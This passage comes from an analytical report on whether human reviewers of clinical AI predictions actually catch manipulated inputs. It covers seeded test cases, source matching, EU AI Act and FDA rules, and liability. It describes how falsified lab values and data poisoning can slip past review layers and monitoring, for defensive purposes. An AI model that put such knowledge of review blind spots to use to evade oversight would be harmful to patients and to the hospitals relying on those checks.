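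Holding a prediction can also take more effort than releasing it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be harmless, but whose AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy. The paper argues that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can't be a reliable failsafe. Software could fill in the failed check and the two conflicting values, so that a hold takes no longer than a release.

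### Insurers' review queues

Health insurance may show what happens to review at much higher volumes. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that American insurers process more than 5 billion payment claims a year. At a large insurer, AI may produce thousands of recommendations a day, each with a confidence score and a suggested action. In Knight's account, reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system then records a name and a time.

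If five reviewers shared 3,000 recommendations over a seven-hour day, they would have 42 seconds for each. Spending more time on complex cases would leave less for the others. Someone submitting a false claim would therefore want it to look simple, so that reviewers approve it along with the simple cases.

Knight also writes that most insurers can show somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation the reviewer saw. Without that record, an investigator can't tell whether the reviewer overlooked a fault or never had a chance to see it.

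The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem, and does not measure review times or how often reviewers reject a recommendation. It explains how approval could become routine, but not how common that is. Insurers' logs or court records would be better evidence.

Knight notes that since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. This requirement protects patients from careless denials but does little against fraud, because someone who submits a false claim wants it approved.

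### Does clinician oversight continue after launch?

One review suggests that oversight usually ends when the software goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the review covered 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system. Yesil doesn't name the review, and several searches failed to find it, so the finding needs confirmation.

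Even if the finding is accurate, it shows only that the 12 studies did not describe such oversight. The hospitals may have had it without reporting it. Twelve studies are also too few to establish that such oversight is almost unknown. If 20% of all deployments had formal oversight, a random sample of 12 would include no deployments with it about 7% of the time. The finding also appears to be about monitoring a model over time, and a hospital could lack that but still have someone release each prediction.

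*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use. In a Black Book Research survey of healthcare providers (*New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging*, 2026), 75% reported that they did not routinely monitor performance after launch, and 84% did not consistently record when staff overrode the AI. Among frequent users of AI, 59% spent at least 30 minutes a day supervising or correcting it. The survey figures come from a market-research press release, so they are weak evidence of the exact rates.

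### How many seeded cases does a hospital need?

Records of overrides alone can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many attacks the reviewers missed, so a hospital needs seeded cases. The number depends on how precise an answer it wants:

number of cases = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. For a detection rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 cases. If reviewers catch 44 of the 96, their detection rate is probably between 36% and 56%. A margin of 5 points would take about 384 cases.

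A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that reviewers rarely miss faults. Reviewers who miss 10% of faults still have a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30 (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score on 30 can't confidently rule out a miss rate just under 10%. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1%, a hospital would need about 300 seeded cases without a single miss.

These numbers apply to each group or fault the hospital wants to measure separately. In the screening study by Evans and colleagues, each radiologist saw only about eight of the added cases on average, so the study could measure the department but not individual radiologists. A hospital that seeds false laboratory values, swapped images and altered explanations would need about 96 of each to compare them.

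If seeded cases make up 1% of what reviewers see, the hospital needs 9,600 reviewed cases to collect 96 seeded ones. With the filter from the earlier example, that means about 42,000 predictions. A higher share would be quicker, but it would make faults seem more common, which could make reviewers more alert and raise the detection rate above its normal level. Even 1% is ten times the assumed attack rate. If the hospital seeds cases at the same rate permanently, however, any extra alertness becomes part of normal review.

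The seeded cases should enter before the filter, because a test that starts with the reviewer would miss the filter's failures. Some should be sound, as half of Evans and colleagues' cases were, so that the hospital can measure false alarms. Reviewers should record why they flagged a case, because someone who holds the readmission patient's score due to the length of stay has not detected the false haemoglobin value.

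A detection rate from seeded cases applies only to faults like those the hospital planted. If staff plant obvious errors, the rate will be higher than it would be against an attacker who chooses plausible values.

### Keeping a seeded case out of patient care

Missing a seeded case is more dangerous in a verification layer than missing a cancer was in the screening study, because the reviewer then releases the faulty prediction. Without another safeguard, the false score could reach the discharge planner's worklist.

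Evans and colleagues gave their test cases fictitious names, birth dates and identification numbers, and blocked them from official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on one learned then that it was a test. The radiologists had agreed to take part. Evans and colleagues say the process was challenging to set up by hand, but think hospitals could make it a routine quality check.

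For a verification layer, a hospital could adapt this approach as follows:

1. Use an invented patient, so that no real person's treatment depends on the case.
2. Keep a list of seeded cases that reviewers can't see, under the control of someone who doesn't review predictions.
3. After a release, have software compare the case with the list and stop any match before it reaches a worklist, order or bill.
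4. After a hold or escalation, tell the reviewer that it was a test before anyone calls a ward or repeats a blood test.
5. Compare the number of cases inserted each day with the number removed, and suspend seeding if they differ.
6. Delete the cases from research and training data, where they would have the same effect as data poisoning.

The invented patient also needs matching entries in a test copy of the laboratory system. Otherwise, every seeded case would fail the check of inputs against their source, and reviewers would soon learn to recognise these cases. Many hospitals may have nowhere to test this. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that, of 27 American healthcare leaders interviewed in 2026, only 44% had a dedicated environment for testing AI.

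If someone added a real patient to the list, the software would discard that patient's prediction after a reviewer had released it. The software should therefore keep real patients' identification numbers off the list.

### Reviewers or technical controls?

The money for reviewers could instead pay for controls that make manipulation harder or expose it automatically. For images, these include the cryptographic signatures described earlier. RSNA also reports a recommendation to add invisible watermarks that embed identity or ownership data in the image, but gives no costs for either measure. None of the works discussed here compares these controls with human review on price or effectiveness, so the table is based on how each one works.

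| Spending | Can stop or expose | Misses | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Scores or explanations that conflict with the patient's record | Plausible false data; most poisoning | With every prediction reviewed |
| Signed images | Any change after the scanner signs the image | Images already false when signed; poisoned models | Mostly with the number of scanners and image systems |
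| Source matching | Values changed between the source system and the model | Values false at the source; poisoned models | With the number of data sources, plus staff time for mismatches |
| Access control | Changes by people without permission | Misuse by authorised staff; stolen accounts | With the number of systems and staff accounts |

A hypothetical comparison shows why source matching is attractive for risk scores. Suppose 6 of the 10 attacks change a value between the laboratory system and the model, as in the false haemoglobin case. Matching software that works as designed catches all 6. If innocent causes, such as late corrections, produce a mismatch in 1 of every 200 sound cases, staff also have to follow up about 50 sound cases. At 10 minutes each, the 56 holds take about 9 hours, or 1.6 hours per attack caught, compared with 135 hours for the reviewer working alone.

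That leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software, which could be high in a hospital with many old systems. Matching catches more attacks than the reviewer only if at least 5 of the 10 happen after the data leaves its source, and attackers who know about matching have a reason to alter the source instead. Access control then becomes more important, because it limits who can change the laboratory's own record.

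To protect against manipulation, a hospital should usually pay for source matching and access control, plus signatures where models interpret images, before it pays people to read every explanation. Reviewers can then spend their time on mismatches that software can't resolve and on predictions that could cause serious harm.

The case for more reviewers is stronger if they also catch ordinary errors, which are probably far more common than attacks. A correctly signed X-ray and a correctly matched blood result can still lead to a wrong prediction. A hospital can test whether reviewers are worth their cost by planting both attacks and ordinary errors, then comparing how many the reviewers catch with how many sound cases they delay.

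## What do the rules require of reviewers, and who answers for a miss?

European and American rules require that people be able to check the output of certain clinical AI systems. None of the main rules requires proof that reviewers catch faults. Only one mentions manipulation, and it makes resisting attacks part of the system's design, not the reviewer's job.

### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

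The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides those duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the hospital.

The provider's duty on human oversight is in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must also supply the system in a way that enables the people in charge of oversight to:

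- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

A hospital could meet these requirements without a verification layer. A readmission score can go straight onto the discharge planner's worklist if the planner understands it and can disregard it. Article 14 requires approval before action only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, not for diagnoses or insulin doses. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

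The provision on automation bias is also modest. It requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of the bias, and the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness may not protect them.

### What it requires of hospitals

Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not say these people must be clinicians, and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. An administrator could therefore do the data checks described earlier, but would probably lack the competence for the clinical ones. Authority should mean the administrator can hold a prediction without first asking a manager, and support should include enough time and a clinician to call.

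The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. That last duty does not explicitly require the data to be genuine, so a false haemoglobin of 13 would not obviously breach it, because haemoglobin is relevant to readmission and 13 is an ordinary value.

If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These duties could limit the damage from a poisoned model, but only after someone notices a pattern.

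Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with Abtahi's estimates of how long manipulation would go unnoticed, which ran to several years in one scenario. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might have no record of the first patients affected. The logs may also omit what the reviewer saw on screen, so the hospital may have to store that separately.

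Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the EU in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the EU AI Act's obligations. Breaking the Act's rules on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### When these duties begin

Dennstädt and colleagues wrote for a deadline of August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, gives delays in preparing technical standards and national systems of assessment as reasons for changing the rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, and sets two dates for high-risk systems:

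| Date | Systems covered | Examples in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Emergency patient triage; risk assessment and pricing for health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, including most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software |

The examples in the first row come from McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for the vast majority. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the rules.

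The 2028 duties could still change. A December 2025 proposal to revise device law would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament had separately proposed a similar change, moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which device law would mainly govern them, but the final agreement did not adopt it.

The date for the readmission model depends on what its developer intends it to do. If it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the 2028 date applies. If it isn't a device, it might still be on the Annex III list, which includes some tools that determine eligibility for services. The European Commission gives the example that a system is high-risk if it evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening, but not if it only identifies people in need of preventive care and nobody uses its output to prioritise, exclude or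 otherwise influence access. A readmission score that determines who gets a home visit influences access, so it looks closer to the screening example.

If a system is already on the market or in use when the Act's requirements for it take effect, the Act covers it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old, unchanged model without ever having to meet Article 14 or 26.

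### When a clinician's review keeps software outside device rules

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

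Software must meet four criteria to be excluded from the definition of a medical device. The first rules out software that analyses medical images or certain diagnostic signals, so a chest X-ray model is a device no matter how well a radiologist can check it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the other three. The software must be intended to display, analyse or print medical information, and to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division into "non-device" and "device" decision support.

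According to the National Law Review, the software should give the professional relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown, to allow independent review. A ranked list of attributions alone might not be enough. If the readmission model had no haemoglobin result and used the average instead, a clinician would need to know that the value was missing, and could not learn this from an attribution of 0.

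Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within minutes is therefore more likely to count as a device than a discharge forecast that staff have a morning to check.

An administrator's review would probably not satisfy the fourth criterion. The guidance, as reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), refers to a "health care professional" who receives the recommendation and can review its basis. An administrator without clinical training does not appear to fit that description. Software intended to give recommendations to administrators would need other grounds to stay outside device regulation.

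A hospital can't change the software's status by adding a reviewer, because the criteria concern what the software is intended to do. Meeting the criteria also doesn't show that the review works. In Jabbour's experiment, many clinicians had evidence of the model's bias on the screen and still followed its prediction. When software qualifies for the exclusion, the FDA has not assessed it as a device, so patients depend more on the clinician's check.

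### State laws on insurers' denials

State health insurance laws are more specific about who must review a decision. They apply when an insurer denies care as not medically necessary. Arizona's HB 2175 requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include an AI system.

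California's SB 1120, as enacted in 2024, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. This person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The tool may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

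California's list of what to examine gives the reviewer some chance of noticing a false value. Suppose a doctor requests an iron infusion for a patient with anaemia, and someone has changed the haemoglobin in the insurer's copy of the record to 13. A reviewer who compares the request with the record would see the contradiction, but might miss it if shown only the AI's recommendation and a list of attributions.

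Neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could technically comply while giving its reviewers well under a minute per case. The laws also don't regulate approvals, so they do little against fraud.

More states may legislate. In *AI state advocacy policy priorities*, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, lists three priorities. One is insurers' use of AI, including when a physician must intervene.

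### Does any rule require proof that review works?

The table compares the rules on the two points that matter most for a verification layer. It includes Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy and cybersecurity.

| Rule | Who reviews | Proof that reviewers detect faults | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People in charge of oversight | Not required | Not mentioned, though reviewers must be able to look for anomalies |
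| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Nobody; the duty concerns the system | Not required; the provider must state the system's accuracy | Data poisoning and misleading inputs, as threats that technical measures must address |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People with competence, training and authority | Not required | Not mentioned |
| FDA's fourth criterion | A healthcare professional | Not required | Not mentioned |
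| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Not required | Not mentioned |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Not required | Not mentioned |

*Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make the model make mistakes.

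This could make some attacks harder, but it may not cover the false haemoglobin value. A laboratory worker with permission to edit results is not obviously an unauthorised third party, and the false value exploits no weakness in the model, which processes 13 correctly. Article 14's reference to anomalies doesn't clearly cover the case either, because the system behaves normally.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of proving that oversight works. An inspector can easily confirm that a hospital has named a reviewer, that the reviewer attended a course, and that the override button works. But a hospital could pass all three checks even if its reviewer releases every manipulated prediction. Testing the reviewer with seeded cases would measure how often they detect manipulation.

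Regulators might be able to ask for such evidence without a new law. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a detection rate would be direct evidence of whether they can. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and these could recommend seeded cases. Without such a request or recommendation, a hospital has little legal reason to find out how many faults its reviewers miss.

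### Who is responsible when a reviewer misses a fault?

The AI Act places duties on providers and hospitals, not on individual reviewers. Articles 14 and 26 do not settle who compensates an injured patient, so the parties could dispute how much responsibility a reviewer takes on by releasing a prediction.

The AMA's brief of November 2026 gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm from clinical AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In its response to the *White House AI Action Plan*, it also called for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in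 limiting their liability, but that does not make its argument about control wrong.

Others place more responsibility on the physician. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes a panellist, Curtis, who said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Curtis also wanted developers to be required to disclose what their tools can and can't do. One practical reason to hold physicians responsible is that a reviewer who could never face consequences might check less carefully. But too much liability could delay sound predictions, because a reviewer who fears blame has a reason to hold every prediction that seems doubtful.

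A required signature can make the reviewer look more responsible than they are. The log records who released the score, but the person who changed the haemoglobin value may never be found. The NHS likewise blamed human error for the false diabetes record, although an AI tool had produced the false statements.

The signature can also give a hospital false confidence. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a speaker named Walter criticises people who assume they no longer have to worry about the AI once a person looks it over.

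A reviewer's blame for a miss should depend on what they could have seen and done. Suppose a reviewer releases the readmission patient's falsified score of 43%, and the patient gets no follow-up and becomes seriously ill at home. If the screen showed only the haemoglobin of 13 and gave no access to the laboratory system, the reviewer had almost no chance of finding the fault. Responsibility then lies mainly with the hospital that set up the review, and perhaps with a provider whose instructions never mentioned checking values against their source. If the software flagged the mismatch and the reviewer had enough time to investigate, the reviewer bears much more responsibility. If the flag appeared but the hospital allowed 42 seconds per case, the hospital again bears a large share.

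In the earlier example of a 30% detection rate, the reviewer missed 70 of 100 manipulated cases, but 40 of those 70 had no visible fault. Blaming the reviewer for every miss would be unfair more than half the time, even before considering workload.

A court might divide responsibility differently, and the law varies between countries and states. A hospital can still make a fair outcome more likely by writing down, before it starts using the system, which checks each reviewer is responsible for and how much time they will have to do them.
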